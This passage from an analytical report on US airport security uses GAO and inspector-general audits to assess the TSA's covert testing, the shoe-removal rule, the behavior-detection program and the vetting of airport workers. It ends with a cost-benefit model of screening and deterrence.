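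It would also explain why the checked-baggage results agreed. A scanner examines checked bags automatically, and the officers who resolve its alarms often work out of the passenger's sight, so it matters less whether they know the tester. Because the two groups' results agreed, the local baggage scores were probably honest, but they may still have been poor. Roth (2015) said in his November statement that the TSA could not independently check whether its baggage scanners were operating at the correct detection standard.

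### Which attacks the tests covered

Even a test that screeners don't expect at all can leave out important attacks. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 attacks that someone could carry out through a PreCheck lane, where passengers keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. Only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations used in fiscal year 2017 involved a PreCheck lane. In that scenario, the tester carried an unassembled, nonmetallic bomb in a carry-on bag.

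Officials told GAO that they chose scenarios mainly by professional judgment about which procedures officers tend to skip or get wrong. They also looked at earlier test results, unclassified news reports and requests from TSA leaders. They did not use the agency's formal risk assessments or consult intelligence agencies. They defended this by saying the tests were meant to check officers on the full range of screening procedures, not to imitate the most likely attackers.

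That is a reasonable way to decide which officers need retraining, but it makes the overall score a poor measure of protection. The TSA still sent the local detection rates every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending, as evidence of how well its screening worked. In October 2018 it told that office that it was reviewing the quality of the results, and it expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

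### How the TSA's other testing office redesigned its tests

The TSA's Inspection office runs separate covert tests, which GAO's 2016 audit calls "red team" tests. They test the machines and procedures as well as the officers. Inspection also once had trouble keeping its tests a surprise, because some testers kept returning to the same airports. In 2016 it hired specialists in statistics and engineering and rewrote its rules.

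| Inspection's rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Choose airports at random within size classes | A sample that says nothing about other airports |
| Have headquarters specialists build and hide every item | Differences in difficulty between teams |
| Tell the airport's director only just before the tests begin | Advance warning |
| Test several checkpoints at once, then leave | Word spreading from one checkpoint to the next |
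| Keep testers away from an airport for a set period after a visit | Officers recognizing them |
| Write the rules for discarding tests before testing starts | Dropping results because they are embarrassing |
| Report a confidence interval with every detection rate | Reading too much into a small sample |

The rule on discarding tests deserves the most attention because an outsider would struggle to spot a violation. Some exclusions are sensible. For example, Inspection leaves out tests of officers who have already faced the same item, since they know what to look for. But a team that decides what to exclude after seeing the results can find a plausible reason to drop almost any failure.

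Inspection also ran larger sets of tests. For one scenario in fiscal year 2016, its testers tried 280 times to get assembled bombs in carry-on bags through checkpoints at larger airports. If the detection rate is near 50 percent and the tests are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about plus or minus six percentage points for 280 tests, compared with about 12 points for the 70 tests in the leaked 2015 results. The result is also easier to interpret than a rate that mixes guns and bombs, because all 280 tests used one kind of threat.

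GAO judged that Inspection's new method produced good information, but it based this judgment on limited evidence. GAO staff watched four of the tests, all at one airport, and reviewed two finished reports. Inspection had run six such scenarios in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 but had finished analyzing only the two covered by those reports. It finalized both reports in July 2018, at least nine months after the testing ended.

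Local tests give a result the same day, and they can identify officers who need training even when the scores are inflated. Federal law bars an officer who fails a covert test from doing that task again until he has completed remedial training. An officer who misses a mock bomb while the test coordinator is standing nearby clearly needs the training, but a pass under the same conditions is much weaker evidence that he doesn't.

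One of Zenko's rules for red teams is that their tests should be independent and unannounced and should resemble what a motivated adversary would do. The local tests broke every part of this rule to some degree. Inspection's new tests come much closer to following it, but Inspection is still part of the agency whose checkpoints it tests, and the airport's director and the local police are told in advance. Some notice is hard to avoid when people are carrying imitation bombs through an airport, so the practical aim is to keep it short and tell as few people as possible.

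### What the TSA already knew

In October 2015, four months after the leak, Roth told a House subcommittee that his auditors' results had not surprised the TSA because the agency does its own covert testing, according to Government Executive's *TSA Chief Notes Progress After January's Passenger Screening Debacle* (2015). Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that those tests had shown similar results.

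This seems to contradict the finding that local tests made screeners look better than they were. Roth most likely meant Inspection's red team tests, which did not depend on local staff and whose results went straight to TSA leaders, but neither news report identifies the tests he had in mind. Or the local scores may have been both inflated and poor. For example, an airport that caught 10 percent of items but reported catching 40 percent would be overstating its performance while still reporting a serious problem. Outsiders cannot rule this out without the rates.

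If Roth did mean the red team tests, TSA leaders were getting bad results from one office while sending the White House better numbers from another. Their main failing would then have been not acting on problems they knew about. Katko, the subcommittee's chairman, made a similar charge at the same hearing. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, he said that many of the vulnerabilities had been known for years and that earlier TSA and DHS leaders had not taken appropriate steps to address them.

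Neffenger gave the hearing more favorable evidence, saying that officers had repeatedly shown in annual proficiency evaluations that they had the knowledge and skill to screen well. Roth said that "the best test of a football team is how they do on Sunday," and he preferred results from the live checkpoint.

The two men's evidence does not conflict. Officers take the proficiency tests on a computer or in an unused screening lane, and they know that someone is grading them. From 2015 they could practice a practical task up to twice before the attempt that counted. An officer may pass such a test and still miss a bomb when a long line of passengers is waiting. This supports the view that the checkpoint was partly a sound measure carried out badly, at least where detection depends on pat-downs and bag searches, but it is not evidence about bombs that the machines cannot detect.

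The proficiency tests also show that insiders do not always grade more leniently than outsiders. An outside contractor graded the tests until 2010. When TSA staff took over that year, pass rates fell, which officials attributed to the new graders being less flexible. Screeners know when they are taking a proficiency test, so familiarity with the graders did not distort the results as it could in a covert test.

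### Were the faults fixed?

Zenko's other rule is that an organization must be willing to hear bad news from its red team and have a plan to fix what the team finds. The TSA's early record was mixed. Between March 2003 and June 2007, Inspection made 43 recommendations based on its covert tests, such as extra training and clearer procedures. The agency had carried out 25 by mid-2008, according to Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008). GAO, whose 2008 audit the article reports on, also found that Inspection did not systematically record why screeners failed, which made it harder to choose a remedy.

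The follow-up on local tests was weaker still. Every six months, TSA headquarters analyzed the results and sent recommendations to the airports, but GAO's 2016 audit found that it neither required airports to act on them nor checked whether they had. Officers who failed still had to retrain, so Zenko goes too far here in calling testing without mandatory repairs pointless and writing that an ignored test can be far worse than none. But retraining an officer does not fix a faulty procedure that every officer follows. GAO reports that the TSA had changed its practice by January 2017, with airports writing improvement plans based on their test results and headquarters monitoring their progress.

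A good plan also depends on a correct diagnosis, since another class on bag searches will do little for an officer who knows how to search a bag but is hurrying to shorten the line. Under the program that began in 2016, testers had to attribute each failure to one of three causes: the officer did not know the procedure, performed it badly, or did not treat it as important enough. The headquarters testers who filled in the forms for the failures GAO watched told it that they assigned one particular cause by default once they had ruled out the other two. DHS researchers had found in 2017 that testers were unsure what the categories meant.

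Some faults are too large for one airport to fix, such as a scanner that cannot detect a certain material. In 2015 the TSA created a central process for these, in which senior officials assign each vulnerability to an office that must lead the repair. By September 2018 Inspection had submitted nine vulnerabilities, three of which directly concerned checkpoint or baggage screening. The process had not closed any of them through repairs:

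- One was closed after two years because the office concerned had changed its policy in response to Inspection's interim findings.
- Three had repairs in progress.
- Two had a responsible office but no repairs in progress.
- Three had waited four, five and seven months for a responsible office, and got one only that month.

TSA officials blamed the delays on the complexity of the threats, the number of offices involved, and changes in leadership and staff. GAO accepted that some repairs take a long time, but pointed out that the process had no deadlines and that no one was responsible for flagging stalled work. When GAO updated Congress in June 2019, the remaining eight faults had been open for between 13 and 39 months.

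The TSA sometimes acted on a weakness while its case was still open. Inspection helped other offices with temporary measures, and in one case it worked on guidance for airports after finding that explosives specialists were using screening equipment incorrectly to clear passengers. A weakness can also remain after its case is closed, because officials close a case when they judge the remaining risk acceptable to the agency, and Inspection retests only some of the repairs.

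Covert tests did lead to at least one change in screening. In early 2016 Security Operations analyzed results from its own covert tests and those run by Inspection and the inspector general, and found that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of objects in crowded bags. It then tried having passengers at many airports put electronics larger than a cell phone in a separate bin. Detection improved in the trial, though GAO gives no figures, and by September 2018 the TSA had introduced the procedure nationwide.

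### What became of GAO's recommendations

The TSA agreed with all nine recommendations in the 2019 audit. GAO has since published the agency's responses, one of which was to stop comparing local and headquarters testers.

| What GAO asked for | What the TSA did |
|---|---|
| Written reasons for the choice of test scenarios | Supplied them in June and September 2019, and GAO closed the recommendation |
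| Local scenarios that reflect known risks | Began in April 2019 to base the number of tests on how likely each attack is |
| Better local tests, a documented check on them, and national analysis of the results | Stopped using headquarters tests as a check in December 2018 and introduced a new program, Index Testing, in March 2020 |
| Deadlines for repairing vulnerabilities, and someone to monitor them | Adopted a revised charter with time frames and milestones by June 2019 |
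| A way to share good practices between airports | Visited 20 of the largest airports in 2019 and opened an internal website in February 2020 |

The remaining recommendation was to clarify how testers assign causes to failures, and one aim of Index Testing is to understand those causes better.

GAO had judged the local results against the headquarters results, but the TSA's own review concluded that neither set was reliable enough for national analysis. Index Testing replaces a large volume of tests with careful ones at selected airports, and it tracks detection rates for certain items over time. That should show whether screening is improving, which the inspector general's scattered audits cannot do.

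GAO closes a recommendation as implemented when the agency has responded adequately, even if screeners don't catch more bombs. In its 2016 audit, for example, GAO looked at a test in which the TSA's X-ray machines insert a picture of a fake weapon into the image of a real bag to keep operators alert. It recommended that the TSA analyze the national results of these tests for trends that could improve training. The TSA studied several months of data and decided they were of little use for designing training. GAO found that reasonable and closed the recommendation, although training had not changed as a result.

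Better evidence would be a series of Index Testing results showing that detection rates rose for the same items. If the TSA has such results, they are not public.

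## Which airport measures were theater, and which only looked like it?

The covert tests of 2015 and 2017 scored the whole checkpoint, so their failure rates don't show which of its rules helped. But critics usually call a single rule theater, most often the one that made passengers take off their shoes. Two less famous measures make good comparisons: a program in which officers watched passengers for signs of stress, and the vetting of airport workers, who reach the planes through doors that passengers never use. Judging each measure requires knowing which attacker it addresses, how much it reduces his chance of success, whether he can avoid it, and who has tested it.

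### The shoe rule and the way around it

On December 22, 2001, Richard Reid boarded an American Airlines flight from Paris to Miami with a high explosive in his shoes. French police had briefly questioned him and let him go, as Roth recalled in his November 2015 statement. The TSA did not make passengers take off their shoes until 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025), an NPR story.

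The rule was meant to stop a specific kind of attacker, a passenger at a US airport with a bomb in his shoes. It would not have caught Reid himself, because it applied at US checkpoints and he boarded in Paris.

The shoe rule also had a large exception, because travelers in PreCheck, the program of lighter screening, kept their shoes on. The TSA expanded the program greatly from 2012, and by late 2015 it operated at about 125 airports. Roth approved of PreCheck for people whom the government had vetted individually, but he objected that the TSA was also giving lighter screening to broad categories of travelers based on questionable assumptions about their risk. Under a practice called managed inclusion, it sent random members of the public through PreCheck lanes without assessing them. The extra layers of security that were supposed to make up for this were often missing. In one case, the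 TSA followed its rules and gave PreCheck screening to a felon with several convictions for violent crimes committed while he belonged to a domestic terrorist group.

The TSA had stopped one form of managed inclusion by the time Roth testified, but an attacker could still have applied for PreCheck. Vetting stops applicants whom the authorities have some reason to suspect, and most of the September 11 hijackers had been unknown to the intelligence agencies. A patient attacker with a clean record could therefore have avoided the shoe rule by enrolling, though the rule would still have applied to attackers who had a record or were unwilling to wait.

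Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the shoe-removal rule for everyone on July 8, 2025. She said that new technology and several layers of screening now made it safe for travelers to keep their shoes on. Her department also promised shorter waits and more "hospitality for travelers," according to a CBS News story published by WTOP, a Washington news station. Caleb Harmon-Marshall, a former TSA officer who writes a travel newsletter, agreed on both points. He told NPR that shoes cause delays when they get stuck in the X-ray machine, and that the TSA's equipment could detect anything harmful in a shoe while the passenger was wearing it.

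Letting passengers keep their shoes on is clearly more convenient, but its safety depends on whether the body scanners can detect items hidden in shoes. The inspector general was already testing checkpoints.

### What happened to the 2025 test results

Seven weeks after Noem's announcement, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent her a "Seven-Day Letter," a rare notice for findings that need swift correction. His auditors had been trying to get threat items through checkpoints. The letter is not public. A press release from the office of Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, cites a Wall Street Journal report that certain body scanners "can't scan shoes" (*Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*). According to the Journal, the inspector general's office concluded that Noem's decision had inadvertently created a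 new vulnerability.

The word "certain" matters because the CBS News story attributes the problem to TSA scanners generally. If only some models miss shoes, an attacker has to find a checkpoint that uses one. That might not be hard, since passengers can see the machines.

Most of what the public knows about the next seven months comes from Duckworth's letter and from CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on correspondence that congressional staff received.

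| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, 2025 | Noem ends the shoe rule |
| August 26, 2025 | Cuffari sends her the urgent letter |
| September 18, 2025 | A memorandum from Noem restricts who may see the key finding |
| November 1, 2025 | Cuffari's office issues its final report |
| January 30, 2026 | The deadline for a formal response passes |
| March 4, 2026 | Cuffari writes to the TSA that he has still received nothing |
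| April 3, 2026 | Duckworth asks the TSA to bring back the shoe rule |
| November 18, 2026 | Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, defends the change |

The September memorandum limited access to the key finding, now classified Top Secret, to 13 people: three members of Congress, two employees of the inspector general, seven DHS employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. None of the TSA's leaders were on the list. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission. Cuffari said the restriction had kept his office from discussing the substance of the audit with the TSA since the day she signed it. He asked her to lift it, without success.

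Keeping such a finding from the public makes sense because attackers could use it to decide where to hide a bomb, but that is no reason to keep it from the agency that operates the scanners. The 2015 results were also classified, but Secretary Johnson called in the TSA's leaders within a day of hearing them.

Noem testified under oath that DHS had already carried out all of the report's recommendations. In his March 4 memo, Cuffari wrote that neither DHS nor the TSA had given his office any evidence of this, "written or oral." The TSA had not even submitted a management decision, the formal response in which an agency says whether it agrees with an audit and what it will do about it.

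In a third account, the TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, testified that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations, according to Duckworth's letter. This is hard to reconcile with a list that excluded TSA leaders, unless the version she read left out the restricted finding or someone gave her permission later. If she read all of it, the restriction no longer explains why the TSA failed to reply.

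The TSA may have fixed the problem without telling the auditors, but an independent test would be needed to verify the fix. Duckworth asked the TSA to restore the shoe rule until the inspector general had retested the checkpoint and confirmed that the fixes worked.

Mullin kept the shoes-on policy. Price (2026), in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*, reports that Mullin told Representative Eli Crane at a House hearing that the change had never put anyone at risk. Mullin may know of classified evidence for this. The absence of attacks since July 2025 would not be enough to show it, because shoe-bomb attempts are so rare that sixteen months without an attack would be likely even if the change had doubled the risk.

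### Did the shoe rule protect anyone?

In the 2025 tests, auditors reportedly found that scanners miss bombs in shoes that passengers are wearing. This doesn't show that the old rule worked, because we would also need to know how often X-ray operators would have found the same bombs in shoes that passengers had taken off.

If the body scanner never detects shoe bombs, the effect of the shoe-removal rule depends on what share of them X-ray operators catch. Catching 60 percent would cut the share that get through from 100 percent to 40, while catching 5 percent would cut it only to 95. Both cases are consistent with the reported finding, and the government has not published the X-ray detection rate.

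Even a high X-ray detection rate would not show whether X-raying shoes was theater, because an attacker can hide a bomb somewhere other than in a shoe, and a well-informed one will use whichever method is most likely to work. The table uses assumed detection rates for shoe bombs of 60 percent for X-ray operators and zero for scanners.

| Chance of success with the best other method | Attacker's best chance with the shoe rule | Best chance without it | Increase |
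|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 95 percent | 100 percent | 5 points |
| 70 percent | 70 percent | 100 percent | 30 points |
| 40 percent | 40 percent | 100 percent | 60 points |

The first row is close to the leaked result for 2015, and the second is at the low end of the leaked range for 2017. When nearly everything got through, the shoe rule could have made little difference to an attacker who knew about it. The same gap matters more as the rest of the checkpoint improves, so if the TSA's screening has improved since 2015, the case for worrying about shoes is stronger. For an attacker who copies Reid, the rule makes the full 60-point difference in every row.

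None of this shows that the rule ever stopped an attack. The best evidence would be a plotter whom officers caught by X-raying his shoes, or one who admitted giving up a plot because of the rule. Duckworth's letter, the most detailed public argument for bringing the rule back, mentions neither. Its only example is Reid, whose attempt came before the rule existed. The rule may have discouraged attempts, but covert tests can't measure that effect.

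The TSA could measure how much the shoes-off rule helps by sending testers with identical mock shoe bombs through the same checkpoints, half with shoes on and half with shoes off, in random order. A large effect would take few tests to detect. If officers caught 5 percent with shoes on and 30 percent with shoes off, 50 independent tests of each kind would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 39 percentage points for the true difference. No such comparison is public, although the rule was in force for 19 years.

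Shoe removal was probably not theater for most of the people who had to do it. An X-ray machine can show what is inside a shoe, so a well-trained operator could have stopped the attack the rule was meant to prevent. The rule was narrow, annoying and easy for a patient attacker to avoid, and it may not have been worth the trouble. Those are good arguments against it, but they don't show that it did nothing.

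The assurance that replaced the shoe-removal rule is harder to call protection than the rule was. If the reported finding is right, officials told travelers that technology had made removing shoes unnecessary, while some of the scanners in use could not adequately screen shoes that people were wearing. Travelers felt at least as safe as before, without a sound reason.

### Watching passengers for signs of fear

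Unlike the shoe rule, which defended against one hiding place, behavior detection was meant to work against any attacker, whatever he carried and wherever he hid it. Under Screening Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT, TSA officers looked for behavior that might indicate stress, fear or deception. The program employed more than 2,800 people and cost about $878 million in fiscal years 2007 through 2012. In principle, it avoids Schneier's main complaint about airport security, because officers don't have to guess the plot in advance.

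Screeners may not be able to recognize a terrorist by his behavior. Roth criticized the behavioral screening program but also gave the best argument for it. Israel relies heavily on such screening, and he described two cases in which alert American officials had stopped terrorists. Still, he thought that differences in size, culture and attitudes to civil liberties made Israel's approach hard to adopt in the US.

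In 1999 a customs officer in Port Angeles, Washington, thought a driver named Ahmed Ressam was acting "hinky" and had his car searched. It contained explosives and timers for an attack on Los Angeles International Airport. In 2001 an immigration officer refused to let Mohammed al-Qahtani into the country because his answers were evasive. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that he was to have been the twentieth hijacker.

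These cases show that an observant official can stop an attack, but they are weak evidence for SPOT. Border officials caught both men, not behavior detection officers at an airport checkpoint, and al-Qahtani's answers to questions gave him away. The cases were also picked out afterward because they were successes. The other 19 hijackers all got into the country, and nobody has counted the innocent people whom officials turned back or searched for seeming nervous.

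There are bound to be many such people. The TSA was screening more than 1.8 million passengers a day when Roth testified, or about 657 million a year. Suppose one of those 657 million is a terrorist, and officers have a 90 percent chance of flagging a terrorist but only a 1 percent chance of flagging anyone else. They would flag about 6.6 million innocent passengers a year, and the chance that any given flagged passenger was the terrorist would be about one in 7.3 million.

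That isn't a decisive objection, because a flagged passenger only gets a closer look. In this example, officers would look closely at 90 percent of terrorists by searching 1 percent of passengers. The program's value depends on the gap between those two rates. If nervous behavior has nothing to do with terrorism, officers will flag only 1 percent of terrorists too. The TSA could then get the same protection by choosing passengers at random, which is much cheaper. An attacker also can't beat random selection by practicing until he looks calm.

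In November 2013, after analyzing more than 400 studies, GAO concluded that the behavior SPOT officers looked for might not be effective in identifying people who posed a risk. It warned that the TSA risked paying for activities that nobody had shown to work. Some of the signs could still be useful, since GAO's finding was that evidence was missing. But after six years and $878 million, it was reasonable to expect the TSA to have better evidence.

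The inspector general's audit of the same year found that the TSA could not ensure that officers chose passengers objectively, show that the program was cost-effective, or justify expanding it. The auditors also criticized how the TSA selected and trained the officers.

Covert tests would be a poor way to evaluate the program. An auditor with a mock bomb isn't about to die or kill anyone, so if officers ignored him, it might be because he didn't show the fear they look for. A better test would compare passengers the officers picked out with others chosen at random, searching both groups equally thoroughly. Terrorists are too rare to appear in either group, but smugglers might not be. If the officers' choices turned up no more hidden contraband than random ones did, that would count against the program, although smugglers may behave differently from suicide bombers.

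By October 2015 the TSA had agreed to all six recommendations in the inspector general's audit, and his office had closed them. They called for a strategic plan with a way to measure performance, more reliable data on referrals, regular training, assessments of the instructors, monitoring of officers' unrelated work, and a process for dealing with problems. An agency could take nearly all of these steps for a method that doesn't work. Roth still called the program "both expensive and ineffective" and planned a further review of its performance, training and selection of officers.

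The evidence available by then that behavior detection protected anyone was weaker than the evidence for shoe removal. But the program, SPOT, was less clearly theater, and "unproven and expensive" describes it better. Security theater has to make people feel safer, and passengers can't take much comfort from officers whose purpose they don't know about.

### The doors that passengers never use

A perfect checkpoint would not stop an attacker who reaches the plane from the tarmac. More than 900,000 airport workers had access to secure areas in 2015. The secured area is where workers load passengers, baggage and cargo onto planes, and everyone there must display a badge (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2016).

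Airport workers must pass three checks before getting a security badge: a TSA security threat assessment, which includes a terrorism check; a fingerprint-based criminal records check; and proof that they may work in the US (Roth, 2016). These checks are aimed at people with a criminal record or known ties to terrorism. They do little to guard against a worker with a clean past who turns to crime after being hired.

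All passengers go through screening, but for years the TSA checked airport workers mainly at random. After an incident in March 2007 drew attention to insiders, the agency expanded two random screening programs, which DHS OIG (2008) described as deterrents. Auditors also examined whether screening every worker was feasible. Security Today's *House Report Criticizes Security Gaps at Airports* (2017) describes a later congressional report that cited press accounts of cleared workers who smuggled guns or drugs, or who had links to militant groups.

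#### Getting in without a badge

In 2012 the inspector general reported on covert tests in which auditors tried to get into secure areas. The results are classified, but Roth said they were as disappointing as those of his office's other covert tests. The weaknesses could give people without clearance "unrestricted and unaccompanied access" to aircraft and checked baggage.

According to Defense Daily, during an earlier round of such tests, TSA officials learned that someone was testing access controls at several airports and alerted their field staff by e-mail. The message revealed the testers' methods, including their use of fake IDs, and described one of the testers. Such warnings can only make security look better than it is, so they can't explain the poor results of 2012.

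#### A terrorism check with parts of the list missing

In 2015 the inspector general had the National Counterterrorism Center check the airport workers against its database of people with suspected links to terrorism. The check found 73 people with terrorism-related codes and active airport credentials, or about one worker in 12,000. A code does not prove guilt, and Roth did not say that any of the 73 had planned an attack.

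The TSA had already vetted these people, but it missed the codes because the rules on sharing information between agencies did not allow it to see all of them. DHS OIG's *TSA can improve aviation worker vetting* (2015) also found that the TSA's systems did not reject records too incomplete to check properly, and that thousands of records had gaps such as a missing Social Security number or an initial instead of a first name.

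The terrorism check came closer to theater than any other measure in this history. Better training would not have helped, because an official who did everything right would still have cleared a worker whose code he was not allowed to see. The check worked only for people whose records the TSA received, and neither workers nor employers could tell who those people were.

It was also easy to repair in principle, since the government already had the information, but the auditors needed 18 months just to get permission to compare the two sets of records. The TSA accepted all six of their recommendations. A July 2016 law then required the agency to work with other agencies to determine which codes it needed, according to the congressional report *Americas Airports The Threat From Within* (2017).

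#### Who checks the airports?

Airports check applicants' criminal records and work permits themselves, and the TSA inspects how well they do it. At larger airports, its inspectors might look at as few as 1 percent of applications. They usually saw photocopies, which can hide signs of forgery.

Reviewing a random 1 percent of applications will miss all but the most common mistakes. If an airport has wrongly approved 20 workers, an inspector has about an 18 percent chance of seeing any of their files, and he then has to recognize what is wrong.

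Badges can also stay active after workers leave. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that an audit test found 62 badges wrongly listed as active. They belonged to people who had stopped working at the airport and whose employers had not reported it. Some employers had collected the badges and others had not. The public version of the audit cited no case of misuse.

#### Badges before background checks

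The inspector general published the most recent audit, in redacted form, on November 4, 2026. It found a more basic failure, which was that airports had given workers security badges before the TSA finished their background checks. *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), an article on a small news site, gives the most detailed account. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026), published in Government Executive, confirms its main points and puts the number of airports at about 20.

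One airport issued a badge on November 27, 2023, while the TSA was still assessing the worker. On December 13 the TSA sent a "Do Not Issue" notice. It later decided that the worker had not shown a legal right to work in the US, and in March 2024 it rejected further documents. The airport revoked the badge on May 24, more than five months after the notice. By the auditors' count, the badge had been active for 177 days. Nothing in the account suggests that the worker was a terrorist or a criminal, but the airport would have received the same notice if the worker had been one.

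The auditors examined 4,658 inspection records from fiscal years 2021 through 2024. When TSA inspectors found that an airport had issued badges too early, they were supposed to return and check that it had fixed the problem, but they did not consistently do so. Some violations lasted as long as 1,082 days, nearly three years.

Airports had little to fear if inspectors did catch them. The TSA took seven enforcement actions against six operators:

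- It counseled one operator.
- It asked two others for plans to correct the problem.
- It sent four warning notices to the remaining three.

In another 19 instances, involving 14 operators, the TSA imposed no penalty, and in one case the auditors could not tell what had happened. Since the TSA fined nobody, an airport short of baggage handlers could issue a badge early to get a worker sooner and, on this record, expect a warning at worst. The TSA's rules allow heavier penalties for serious violations, but these are a weak deterrent if the agency never imposes them.

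The auditors also compared 457 applicant records from five airports with the TSA's own system and found discrepancies. In one case, the airport had requested secure-area access for a worker whom the TSA's system listed as needing access only to a public area. The account does not give an overall error rate, and the government has blacked out several key figures in the public version of the audit, so it is impossible to say what share of badge holders got into secure areas without clearance.

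#### Fifteen years of the same fault

In 2011 the inspector general had already found missing or inaccurate information on 95,961 people in airports' badge records. His office had also told Congress that the TSA needed to verify that airports finished the checks before issuing badges. Bureaucracy Times' *Fifteen Years of Airport Security Warnings, Reforms, and Familiar Failures at TSA* (2026) compares the two audits and finds the same kinds of failure in both, but notes that this does not prove that the faults were continuous or occurred at the same airports.

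In between, the TSA expanded its criminal background checks, introduced repeated checks on people who already had badges, and issued new guidance on enforcement. GAO verified several of these changes. The TSA has also reminded airports that they need a cleared threat assessment before they issue even a badge for public areas, according to *Security Policy Alert*, a notice from the airport executives' association (AAAE). But in a 2020 audit, GAO found that the TSA's program against insider threats lacked performance goals with targets and deadlines, which made it hard for the agency to tell whether its approach was working.

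Vetting workers before they get a badge is a sound idea that the TSA and some airports carried out badly. Done properly, it would keep out people with disqualifying records, so it isn't theater in the way the office ID check is. That is less clear at airports where TSA inspectors found a violation and never went back. Those cases resemble the unconnected camera that its owner knowingly leaves up, because after the 2011 warning the TSA could hardly claim it didn't know what to look for.

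Probably no one neglected worker vetting to put on a show. Passengers don't see badge offices and wouldn't feel less safe if one fell behind on its paperwork. Bueno de Mesquita's model, in which governments spend too much on security that voters can see and too little on the rest, is a more likely explanation. Roth said in 2015 that keeping intruders out of restricted areas had a lower priority than running the checkpoints.

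That order of priorities makes little sense against an attacker who is willing to take an airport job. He can use the worker entrance, so better scanners at the checkpoint won't lower his chances. The inspector general's audits show where the paperwork failed, but they don't measure how likely such a person is to get a badge or how long he could keep it. Auditors could find out by submitting fictitious applicants whom the TSA has arranged to reject, then counting the days until each airport cancels the badge.

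## Can screening that misses most test items still be worth having?

A checkpoint that misses about 19 mock items in 20, as the leaked 2015 result implies, could still protect passengers in ways that covert tests don't measure. It might discourage some attackers from trying and force others to use smaller, less reliable bombs. It might also reassure travelers who would otherwise drive, which is more dangerous than flying. The evidence for these benefits is uneven, and screening has large costs.

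### How a small chance of capture adds up

Screening that catches only 5 percent of attackers may still deter a plot that needs several people, because officers have a chance to catch each one. If officers catch each plotter with probability *p*, independently of the others, they will catch at least one of *n* plotters with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of catching each person | One plotter | Five plotters | 19 plotters |
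|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 23 percent | 62 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 67 percent | 99 percent |

Nineteen hijackers took part in the September 11 attacks. If each had faced even a 5 percent chance of capture, at least one arrest would have been more likely than not. One arrest might not have stopped the others, especially if they were already boarding at other airports, but it would have given the police someone to question.

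The formula stops working when plotters share a method. Suppose officers catch one kind of hidden bomb half the time and nine other kinds never. A plotter who picks a kind at random has a 5 percent chance of being caught. But if five plotters all use the same kind, the chance that officers catch at least one of them is only about 10 percent, and it is about the same with 19 plotters. A careful group can also hide something harmless in the same way beforehand and see whether anyone finds it.

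Plotters can also send fewer people. A bombing needs only one passenger, and Reid boarded alone. Screening that misses most items therefore protects more against teams of hijackers than against bombers, because a team gives screeners more chances to find something.

Whether a given chance of capture, *p*, deters plotters depends on what they stand to lose. Let *G* be how much they value success and *L* how much they would lose through capture. An attack looks worthwhile to them if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently if *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If capture is as bad for them as success is good, officers would have to catch half of all attackers to deter them. If capture is ten times as bad, catching about 9 percent is enough. Prison may not frighten a man who plans to die, but the organization that sent him could lose its bomb maker and its other recruits if he talks. Organizations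 may therefore be easier to deter than lone attackers. Plotters also act on the *p* they believe in, and press reports of a 95 percent failure rate presumably lowered it.

Some evidence suggests that plotters avoid US airliners. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) cites 124 cases of planned Islamist terrorism in the US since September 11, none of which targeted airliners there. If each plot had had a 5 percent chance of targeting an airliner, the chance that none of the 124 would have done so is less than one in 500.

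This is better evidence than an absence of attacks, because it shows that plotters existed and chose other targets. It doesn't show that the checkpoint was the reason. Cockpit doors or the no-fly list may have deterred them, or they may have found targets on the ground easier anyway. Reid and the man who tried to detonate a bomb in his underwear in 2009 both boarded abroad, which could mean that US checkpoints deterred such attacks or only that the plotters lived elsewhere.

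Deterrence may also move an attack to another target instead of preventing it, and Stewart and Mueller think a sensible terrorist would give up on airliners. That would make airline passengers safer, but the country would benefit only if an attack on the new target would be less deadly or less likely to succeed.

### Forcing attackers to use weaker bombs

A bomber who expects a search needs a device small enough to escape notice but large enough to destroy an aircraft. Stewart and Mueller estimate that 35 percent of such bombs would fail if a terrorist organization with materials and training built them, and 80 percent if a lone attacker did. They also estimate, from bombings since 1960, that an airliner has a 50 percent chance of surviving an explosion in the cabin. If nobody on board intervened, an organization's bomb that got aboard would therefore have a 32.5 percent chance (0.65 × 0.5)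 of bringing down the plane.

Without screening, the attacker could bring a bigger and simpler bomb. Suppose it would go off 90 percent of the time and destroy the plane in 90 percent of those cases, for an overall chance of 81 percent. A checkpoint that only made him switch to the smaller bomb would cut his chance of success by 60 percent without catching anyone. Both 90 percent figures are invented, but screening could plausibly work this way, and a covert test in which the smaller bomb got through would be recorded simply as a failure.

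The argument requires that officers would catch the bigger bomb, or at least that the attacker thinks they would. Testers could check whether officers catch bigger bombs by carrying mock bombs of several sizes and reporting a detection rate for each. The size of the devices in the 2015 tests is secret, so the results neither support nor refute the argument.

### What screening buys for its money

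To estimate what each part of aviation security contributes, Stewart and Mueller model an attack by a determined terrorist organization as a series of 18 obstacles, starting with intelligence work and ending with the chances that the bomb is defective and that the aircraft survives. Each obstacle has some probability of stopping the attack, and multiplying the chances of getting past each one gives the attacker a 6.9 percent chance of success.

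The value of a measure is the amount it takes off that chance, multiplied by how often attacks happen and how much a successful one costs. Dividing by the price of the measure gives a benefit-to-cost ratio:

ratio = (attack probability × loss × risk reduction) ÷ cost

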